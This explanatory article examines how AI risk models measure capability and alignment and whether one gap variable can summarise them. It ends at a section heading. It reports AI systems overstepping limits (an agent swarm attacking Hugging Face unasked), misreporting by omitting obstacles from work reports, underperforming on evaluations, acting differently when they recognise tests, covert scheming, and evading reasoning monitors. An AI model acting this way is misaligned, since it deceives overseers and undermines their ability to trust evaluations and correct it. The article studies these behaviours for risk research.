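# How risk models compare AI alignment progress with capability, and whether one gap variable is valid

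## Capability, alignment and risk: the terms and the basic arithmetic

Quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk usually track both capability, meaning what an AI system can do, and alignment, the degree to which the system pursues the goals its developers intend. Neither determines the risk alone. A weak system with bad goals can do only limited damage, while a powerful system that reliably does what its developers want is dangerous mainly because of what people ask it to do. Many models then combine the two measures into a single number, called a gap variable, and use only that number in later calculations. It may be a difference, a ratio, or the number of years by which one measure trails the other.

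The idea of a gap comes from a claim that many people in the industry now make publicly, that capability is outrunning alignment. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most advanced models signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), which warns that capability could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". One signatory, Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment preparedness at OpenAI, added that efforts to reduce the risks may not keep up with development. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for slower capability gains so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". The press soon added the word "gap". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* paraphrased Amodei as writing that safety work is falling behind and the gap is widening.

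All of these statements compare speeds without giving units. To turn the claim into a number, a modeller has to pick a measure for alignment and one for capability, then put both on one scale. This requires an exchange rate for how much alignment progress offsets one unit of capability. The modeller also has to specify how the resulting gap affects the chance of disaster, since a gap of 3, for example, doesn't by itself imply any level of risk.

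### Four meanings of "alignment is behind"

Before any of that, it helps to ask what exactly is behind. Amodei's essay alone touches on four candidates.

He discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face. He writes that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. Here he is talking about how aligned particular systems are, and he treats capability as something that can rise while alignment stays the same. Elsewhere he argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it "to advance alignment". This is alignment progress, the growth of the whole field's methods for shaping what models do, seeing inside them and testing them, and of the knowledge behind those methods. When he mentions the share of Anthropic's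 work that goes into studying and addressing risks, he is describing effort. His proposals for outside evaluators inside the companies and for coordination among governments concern society's wider capacity to keep AI under control.

These four can move separately. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Effort is the share that goes to safety research. That research produces safety knowledge, a quantity S that lowers the danger of later systems. In Gan's scenario, the company normally spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety. If it switched to 100 percent, effort would rise 20-fold, but learning would go only about 2.7 times as fast. This is because half of the normal learning comes from studying models the company has already deployed,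 which needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns. Using the safety budget to measure progress in this scenario would therefore overstate the speed-up about sevenfold. Gan's parameters are illustrative and are not presented as estimates.

Good alignment methods do not guarantee aligned systems either, because a company in a hurry can skip a technique that works. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back.

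Control capacity is broader still. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define it as the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. An outside evaluator who can stop a training run adds to this capacity without making the model any better aligned. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap as capability minus control capacity, but concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure on a single scale, so the subtraction is conceptual shorthand until someone supplies one. A risk model that compares capability with control measures a different gap from one that compares it with alignment, even if both plot a line labelled "safety".

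### Hazard, and how it adds up

Most of the models that try to reach a probability of catastrophe go by way of a hazard rate. This is the chance, per unit of time, that catastrophe strikes at a given moment in a world that has escaped it so far. Adding up the hazard over a whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

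The exponential comes from multiplying survival probabilities. If the period is divided into very short slices, the world must survive every slice to survive the whole period, so the slices' survival probabilities multiply. As the slices shrink, their product approaches $e^{-H}$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

In Gan's worked example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of H = 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent. Adding the monthly hazards would give 12 percent, which is too high because a catastrophe can occur in December only if none has occurred by the end of November. The difference is small here but grows as H increases. A 75 percent probability of catastrophe leaves a 25 percent chance of survival, which requires H = ln 4, or about 1.386.

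So a hazard, unlike a probability, can exceed one. The hazard reaches 1.20 a month at the end of Gan's full-speed scenario. If it stayed at that level for a month, the probability of catastrophe would be about 70 percent.

The 75 percent figure is itself a judgment. Gan takes it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example covers an 18-month period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan also cites much lower figures: 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. These correspond to cumulative hazards of roughly 0.29 and 0.05 to 0.11, respectively.

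They are not strictly comparable, because a value of H only has meaning for a stated event over a stated period. Gan's event is an irreversible loss of human control, and Gan adds up hazard only until the 18-month stretch (or its slowed-down version) ends. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) covers a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero, and adds up hazard over the whole future.

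### Stocks, flows and logarithms

A stock is an amount at a given moment, like the water in a bath. A flow is the rate at which that amount changes, like the water coming through the tap each minute. The level of capability is a stock, and capability progress is its flow. Safety knowledge is also a stock, and its flow is the safety yield, which is the knowledge that a month of safety research produces.

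The hazard at any moment depends heavily on stocks, meaning how capable current systems are and how much is known about making them safe. Public statements about alignment mostly compare flows, or how fast capability and alignment are growing, as in the phrase "keeping up." Knowing only that capability is growing faster than alignment is not enough to tell whether the situation is dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki note that their own gap can widen while existing safeguards still have margin to spare, and that it can hold steady at a level that was unsafe to begin with.

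Risk models treat safety knowledge as a stock because a method that researchers find this year may still protect next year's systems. Modelers have to assume how well the method carries over to stronger systems, and Gan finds that the results are sensitive to this assumption. The size of the yield is even less certain. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying AI models for alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and that researchers learn far more from today's models. This implies that the yield has risen, but Gan notes that nobody has measured it in units of hazard.

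The logarithms are used because protection tends to reduce hazard proportionally. A monitoring method that catches half of all dangerous actions halves the hazard, whatever its initial size, and a second, independent method of the same quality halves what is left. Gan therefore multiplies the unprotected hazard by $e^{-S}$, so equal additions to S reduce the hazard by equal proportions. At a given level of capability and a given pace, adding ln 2 (about 0.693) to S halves the hazard, and adding ln 2 again leaves a quarter of the original.

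In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual effort adds 0.086 to S, which cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent, so halving the hazard takes about eight months. Without any protection, the final model's hazard is about 57 times what the scenario's regulator will accept. Reducing it to that level requires an S of about 4.05, the natural logarithm of 57, which is equivalent to 5.8 halvings.

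When the probability is high, halving the hazard reduces the probability by less than half. The table starts from the 75 percent case, on the assumption that the extra knowledge is in place before the period begins.

| Added to S | Cumulative hazard H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.386 | 75% |
| ln 2 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 2 ln 2 | 0.347 | 29% |
| 3 ln 2 | 0.173 | 16% |
| 4 ln 2 | 0.087 | 8% |

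The first halving takes off 25 percentage points and the fourth takes off about 8, though each costs the same amount of knowledge.

Logarithms partly explain the appeal of a gap variable. The log of the hazard is the log of the unprotected danger minus S. If that danger also rises exponentially with capability, the log of the hazard rises linearly with capability and falls linearly with safety knowledge, so it is tempting to track only the difference between the two.

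### State hazard and step hazard

Two situations with the same capability and the same safety knowledge can still accumulate different amounts of hazard, because hazard has two sources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between them in *Superintelligence* (2014), and *State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum, credits him with the distinction.

State hazard is risk that builds up with the time spent in a given condition. The standard example is an asteroid strike. If nobody deflects the asteroids, a strike by 2030 is more likely than a strike by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a technological example, a world that knows how to make nuclear weapons. For AI, the state hazard comes from running a model of a given capability, because each further month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions.

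Step hazard is the risk that each advance adds, however long the advance takes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it transition risk, and their examples are research in a frontier virology lab and building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. The danger comes from making the new thing, so step hazard falls to zero if development stops.

Suppose a deployed model has a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the step to its successor adds a total hazard of 0.05. If the developer takes the step after six months, H is 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11, a probability of about 10 percent. If the developer waits a year, H is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, a probability of about 16 percent. The extra six months add 0.06 of state hazard and don't reduce the hazard of the step.

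Delay helps only if something useful happens in the meantime. In Gan's scenario a 12-month pause at the start adds just 0.018 of cumulative hazard, since the early model is not very dangerous, while the knowledge gained in that year cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent. (This is no evidence that pauses work. Gan set the safety yield so that the pause would produce the AI Futures Project's own guess of 40 percent.)

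Whether faster progress is dangerous depends heavily on how much AI risk comes from the level of technology and how much from the speed of advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if hazard depends only on the level of technology, moving faster through a range of levels lowers cumulative risk or leaves it unchanged, because civilisation spends less time at the dangerous levels. Permanent stagnation at any constant hazard, however low, eventually ends in catastrophe. If hazard is instead proportional to the speed of advance, speed doesn't change cumulative risk, because going twice as fast doubles the hazard and halves its duration. Speed adds danger directly only when hazard rises more than in proportion to it, so that running several risky experiments at once is worse than running them in sequence. Even then, the policy response can offset the added danger.

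Nobody has established how the hazard from AI splits between the two sources. The EA Forum page calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Gan assigns half of the hazard at full speed to each source, which is also an assumption.

### Differential technological development

The practice of comparing rates of progress is older than current AI. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term in its title to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The idea is that humanity should slow dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that make it safer. Bostrom restated it in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, and in recent years people have applied it to synthetic biology and artificial superintelligence. It shifted attention from the overall speed of technological progress to the order in which technologies arrive. Current calls to slow capability while alignment research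 continues apply the same principle to a single industry.

Overall speed still matters, though. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that where some risky technology already exists, general progress can lower risk indirectly, by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. The growth rate that minimises risk is then typically above zero, and it may be high.

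The principle of differential development requires only a choice of what to advance faster relative to what. A risk model must also specify how much safety knowledge makes up for a given advance in capability, and whether that rate is the same for weak systems as for strong ones. Suppose a formula gives the same gap for two worlds, one with weak systems and hardly any alignment methods, the other with powerful systems and excellent methods. If the two worlds face the same hazard, and the same holds for every such pair, then the gap can replace the two separate variables. Statisticians call such a number a sufficient summary, because it keeps everything in the underlying variables that matters for the prediction. If the hazards differ, the formula has discarded information the forecast needed.

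## How capability and alignment progress are each measured

A gap formula needs one number for capability and another for alignment. For capability, modellers can choose among several scales that outside groups maintain and update. Alignment has no such scale, so modellers use proxies such as spending, test scores and expert opinion, each of which tracks risk only if certain assumptions hold.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

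A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period by combining 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, maintains the index and described its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), written with researchers at Google DeepMind.

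The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. In Epoch AI's formula, the score to expect from a model on a benchmark is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, so a benchmark is rated hard if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, but it needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near 0 or 100 percent carry little information.

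The slope determines how quickly scores climb as models improve. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

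The zero point and unit size of Epoch's scale are arbitrary. Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then matched it (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

Do equal steps on this scale mean equal amounts of capability? Rearranging the formula gives one precise sense in which they do. If $p$ is the expected score, then

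$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b (C_m - D_b)$$

Ten extra ECI points therefore multiply the odds $p/(1-p)$ by a fixed factor on each benchmark, whatever the model's starting ECI. The factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and 2.2 on WeirdML. This makes the ECI an interval scale, like degrees Celsius. Only differences are meaningful on such a scale, so a model at 174 is not 16 percent more capable than one at 150.

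Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, doubts that even differences between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are meaningful. He compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increment of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The statistical model imposes the spacing between scores. If the underlying data show only which AI model is better, not by how much, they can't settle whether progress is accelerating. Epoch AI partly concedes this, describing the scale as linear "in theory" and warning that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI units.

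The dispute affects claims about the pace of progress, which rely on equal steps in the capability scale. In November 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capability there is advancing at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A critic who rejects the spacing of the ECI can accept that Anthropic's models keep improving but reject the estimate that progress has doubled in speed, at least as far as it depends on the index. Estimates also depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent unreleased models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A risk model that uses public scores can therefore understate the capability of the systems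 that companies already run internally.

Developers can also distort the index in either direction. Epoch notes that they can tune a model for particular benchmarks, which inflates its score. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes that regulators use something like the ECI to decide how much computing power companies may put into research. The group worries that this would give companies a reason to make their models underperform, but thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research for signs of it.

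### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability in units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

METR first times people with the relevant expertise on a set of software and reasoning tasks. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time $t$:

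$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is 50 percent. Epoch uses the same S-shaped curve but infers task difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases it on how long people took. According to METR's summary of the paper, human time predicts success well. The models of early 2025 almost always managed tasks that take people less than four minutes, and they rarely managed tasks of more than about four hours.

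A horizon of 16 hours refers to tasks that take a person 16 hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. The number applies only to tasks like the ones METR tested, so it doesn't mean that the model can do every job that takes a person two working days.

To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 50 percent, METR needs enough tasks on both sides of that length, including ones long enough for the model to fail. Once a model passes nearly all the tasks, the data fit a horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 100. METR hit this limit in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon it could only estimate as at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had.

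METR extended the set in November. The title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), summarizes the finding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The human times for the new long tasks are estimates, so they are less reliable than the recorded times used in the original measure. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful.

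Time has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one time horizon twice as long as another. But each doubling may not represent the same increase in capability. Going from one minute to two may require very little, while going from one month to two may require a model to plan and recover from its own mistakes in a new way. Charts usually give every doubling the same height, but only because they use a logarithmic axis by convention. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. Nobody has shown that this rate still holds, but if it does, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 would amount to nearly five doublings, or a horizon about 28 times as long.

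The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. However, counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America cites. An error of this size is probably tolerable when estimating when capability will cross some threshold, but a model that subtracts an alignment score from today's horizon would carry the whole error into the gap.

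Ramez Naam makes a more basic complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the horizon measures performance on benchmarks and real work is messier. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons on actual work. By his reading, OpenAI's horizon at 80 percent reliability also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Hong (2026) found something similar on a small scale in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of employees. These results don't contradict METR's, since the tasks differ, but a risk modeller still has to decide which kind of task resembles the dangerous ones. Breaking into a computer system has a clear test of success,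 like the tasks on which models improve fastest, but running a secret plan for months in a changing organisation looks more like the messy work Naam describes.

### An index between two milestones

Models of takeoff, the period in which AI systems greatly speed up AI research, often need a scale for systems that don't exist yet. A modeller can set one milestone at 0 and a later one at 1, then measure progress between them. The AI Futures Project's 18-month example from the previous section runs between two suitable milestones, which the group calls Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

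If the index rises evenly over a full-speed takeoff, a step of 0.1 is always 1.8 months of full-speed progress. If a regulator halves the pace, the step takes twice as much calendar time but still represents the same progress, which makes slowdowns easy to compare. Equal steps represent equal amounts of undisturbed development time but not necessarily equal gains in ability, so a modeller has to add a separate assumption about how much more dangerous a system at 0.9 is than one at 0.8. Placing a present-day system on the index also requires a forecast of how far away the milestones are.

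### Whether capability is one quantity

All three measures reduce capability to a single number before anyone considers alignment. There is decent evidence that this loses little information for benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, so a model that is good at maths is usually good at coding too.

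Epoch looked for anything left over by running a principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captured about half the variance, with positive and fairly similar weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and bad at vision and the hardest maths. Anthropic's Claude models had the five highest scores and OpenAI's models the five lowest, hence the name "Claudiness".

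Epoch describes two worlds that could produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives all the scores, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding without its models also becoming exceptional at advanced maths.

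This matters for risk models because, in a contingent world, a company could stop investing in one dangerous skill, or invest heavily in it, and the general index would barely move. The index's subject scores already diverge somewhat. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scored 170 in maths but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167, so the ranking reverses in the subject that matters most for automating AI research. Modellers can't simply switch to the subject scores, because Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* cautions against using them for long-term trends.

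Other researchers have counted the dimensions differently. The *ADELE technical blog* lists one study that found a single factor in language models' scores and another that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). It attributes the difference to the changing population of models and to sets of benchmarks too narrow to cover the full range of cognitive tasks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* fits four skills per test-taker and includes humans, who easily solve some benchmarks that AI models fail. One number therefore works tolerably for ranking current models against each other, but less well for comparing them with people, as many catastrophe scenarios require.

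### What it would mean to measure alignment

Measuring alignment involves a problem of definition that measuring capability mostly doesn't. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that a bad outcome doesn't prove misalignment, since an aligned system can do harm by accident. A misaligned system may also never get the chance to do harm. If researchers decide what developers "intended" only after seeing the result, they can call almost any harm misalignment, so a usable measure needs a target fixed in advance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would count as misaligned on such a measure even if the attack had failed, because they recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued anyway.

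That test covers a single action, but a risk model needs a number for how much alignment progress has reduced the danger from systems that mostly don't exist yet. In practice, people use four substitutes for that number.

### Inputs

Researchers and computing power are the easiest things to count. Measuring alignment progress by the number of safety researchers assumes that each new researcher adds about as much as the last, that they work on problems that will matter for stronger systems, and that companies use the results. The first assumption can fail badly, as in Gan's scenario in the previous section, where 20 times the effort gave only 2.7 times the learning.

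Measuring the share of computing power that goes to safety also requires someone to decide what counts as safety. The AI Futures Project wants US companies to devote a minimum share to it, perhaps 5 percent at first and later 25. It expects a regulator to struggle with the distinction, since companies know far more about their own research and most research is probably a mixture of safety and capability. It proposes making companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety allocation. A company that used the allocation for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

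Even then, some safety effort also advances capability. In the group's own modelling, devoting 25 percent of computing power to safety helps capability as much as devoting a further 5 percent directly to capability research. The companies' official allocation to capability research in that scenario is also 5 percent, so the side effect doubles the effective allocation. A gap variable that counted the 25 percent as alignment effort and only the official 5 percent as capability effort would misstate both.

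### Safety benchmarks and "safetywashing"

Benchmark scores measure outcomes more directly than inputs do. Researchers have built tests for truthfulness, bias, ethical judgment, resistance to misuse and many other properties. Treating a rising score as progress in reducing risk assumes that the test measures something that greater capability alone wouldn't improve.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on the models of its time. The researchers took dozens of models' scores on standard capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, as Epoch later did. This component accounted for roughly three quarters of the variance. They used each model's position on it as that model's capability score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

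Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Benchmarks for social bias had little correlation with capability. Safety scores on WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in making weapons, had a strong negative correlation, because more capable models generally know more. The paper's title refers to how companies can use the positive correlations to present an ordinary capability gain as a safety advance.

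The consequence for a gap variable takes one line of algebra. Put both scores on a standardised scale and suppose that alignment $A$ relates to capability $C$ as $A = rC + e$, where $r$ is the correlation and $e$ is everything specific to alignment. Then

$$C - A = (1 - r)\,C - e$$

With $r = 0.8$, the alignment score rises by 0.8 for each unit of capability, so the measured gap widens by only 0.2 even if nobody does any alignment research. Most of the "alignment progress" on the chart would be capability gains counted a second time and subtracted from the gap.

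A safety benchmark may still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. Some safety properties may improve as models become more capable, because a model that understands an instruction better can follow it better. In that case the score reflects a real benefit, but it can't be used to tell whether alignment research is adding anything.

The correlation with capability also doesn't always hold, so a modeller can't correct for capability once and reuse the correction for the next generation of models. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, although OpenAI considers them its most capable released models for cybersecurity. They were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI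 also saw regressions in their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and adjusted what they refuse in response. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several AI agents got better at achieving their goals while becoming less aligned.

### Automated behavioural audits

Developers now rely heavily on audits in which one AI model tests another. In Anthropic's version, researchers write many starting scenarios. An auditor model plays the user and simulates the surroundings, such as a company's email system, while the model under test responds. A third model reads the transcripts and scores them for traits such as deception, flattery or willingness to help with misuse. Anthropic publishes the average scores in the system card beside those of earlier models.

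These audits cover far more situations than a fixed benchmark, and researchers can change the scenarios when a model has learned the old ones. Treating a better average score as lower risk assumes that the scenarios resemble the situations where a catastrophe could start, that the judging model detects subtle misbehaviour, that the model under test behaves as it would in real use, and that its power and access to the world stay the same.

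That last assumption failed with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's April 2026 system card described the model as the best-aligned the company had released on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also as probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can put clients in greater danger because they hire a good guide for harder climbs. Similarly, a stronger model gets more autonomy and better tools, and its rare failures can do more damage.

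Anthropic's risk rating later moved the same way, from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. The change by itself could mean that alignment got worse, capability rose or Anthropic became less sure of its own tests. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also estimated in the Opus 5.5 card that AI was speeding up progress at least 1.5-fold, so capability was clearly a factor.

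The Mythos case illustrates why an audit average can't measure risk by itself. The case is still consistent with a gap variable, since a gap can widen while alignment improves if capability improves by more. But a gap variable requires a figure for how much better the audit scores would have had to be to keep the risk constant, and neither card gives one.

### Expert judgment

A modeller can ask people who know the systems to estimate risk directly instead of relying on proxies. The AI Futures Project proposes that outside assessors with employee-level access each estimate the existential risk that a company will run over a specified future period. The government would average the estimates using fixed weights and could require companies to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month. Experts can consider evidence that no score captures, such as whether a company's managers would really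 shut a model down.

This approach works only if the experts are accurate, and there are no past catastrophes to check them against. The forecasts in the previous section differ widely, though they cover different events and periods. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to press assessors to find their AIs safe, and doubts that anyone can easily build an institution that resists this pressure.

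Expert risk estimates and Anthropic's rating already take the system's capability into account. They estimate what a risk model is meant to output, so a modeller who uses one as the alignment score and subtracts it from capability counts capability twice. To measure alignment separately, the modeller would have to ask experts how risky a system of some fixed capability would be with last year's alignment methods and with this year's.

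### Averages and worst cases

Benchmarks and audits mostly report averages, but a single failure can cause a catastrophe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) separates two differences between capability and alignment research that people often conflate. The first is that capability researchers show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers have to show that it won't do something even under pressure. The second is that capability researchers care about typical performance, while alignment researchers have to put a limit on how bad the worst case can be. A score of 99.9 percent would be excellent in most fields, but alignment researchers still need to examine the other 0.1 percent.

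The number of test trials limits how rare a failure they can reliably detect. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. This falls to 5 percent when $pn$ is about 3, so a thousand tests without a failure rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3 percent. A model that takes a million consequential actions a day and fails disastrously once in 100,000 would cause about ten disasters a day, but it would take about 300,000 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one such failure in testing. Großmann makes the general point that rare failures accumulate when systems operate at scale.

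The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. In practice, attackers look for inputs that the testers missed. The error from a limited sample is usually tolerable when measuring capability, since a few unusual problems barely change an average, but alignment tests need to measure those unusual cases.

Published research does little to address this problem. Navaie coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations properly and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With one coder and ten papers the uncertainty is large, but the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification is still only 28 percent.

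### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when it suspects a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes training OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding information. The training cut the rate of covert actions in tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that this was a test of alignment. When the researchers altered that reasoning to make the models more aware of the test, covert behaviour fell, and when they made the models less aware, it rose. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test.

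A toy calculation shows roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose a model recognises a share $w$ of tests and never misbehaves in those, but otherwise misbehaves at a rate $r$. Testers will measure a rate of $(1-w)r$. If $w$ rises from 50 to 90 percent between two generations, measured misbehaviour falls to a fifth with no change in $r$. Real models won't fit these assumptions exactly, and nobody knows $w$ well, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

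Newer models seem to recognize tests more often. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than their predecessors did, and that Anthropic says this limits the tests' reliability. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) isolated one cause by training models further on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. Such texts are common on the internet, so developers may unintentionally inflate their own safety scores.

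Reading a model's reasoning is one way to check whether it is behaving well only because it is being tested, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz concludes that when a stronger model gets similar alignment scores, developers are losing ground, because the scores become more misleading and the challenge grows. He is plausibly right about the direction, though the card doesn't measure how much ground they are losing. If he is right, the error in the alignment score grows with capability, so a modeller can't treat it as random noise that averages out over many tests. The error would make the gap look smaller just as systems become more dangerous.

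## How the parts of alignment are combined into one score

Even with a perfect measure of every part of alignment, a modeller would end up with several numbers, and a gap variable has room for only one. Six components come up often:

- specifying goals, which means stating what the developers want precisely enough to train on;
- training those goals into a system, so that it also pursues them in situations the training didn't cover;
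- oversight, which means checking the system's work, including work that people can't easily judge;
- interpretability, which means working out from a model's internal activity what it is doing and why;
- robustness, which means keeping its behaviour good under attack and in unfamiliar conditions;
- detecting deception, which means noticing when a system only pretends to share its developers' goals.

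Suppose each component has a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully reliable). There are at least four common ways to combine the scores, and each assumes a different theory of what keeps an AI system safe.

### Four rules and their theories of safety

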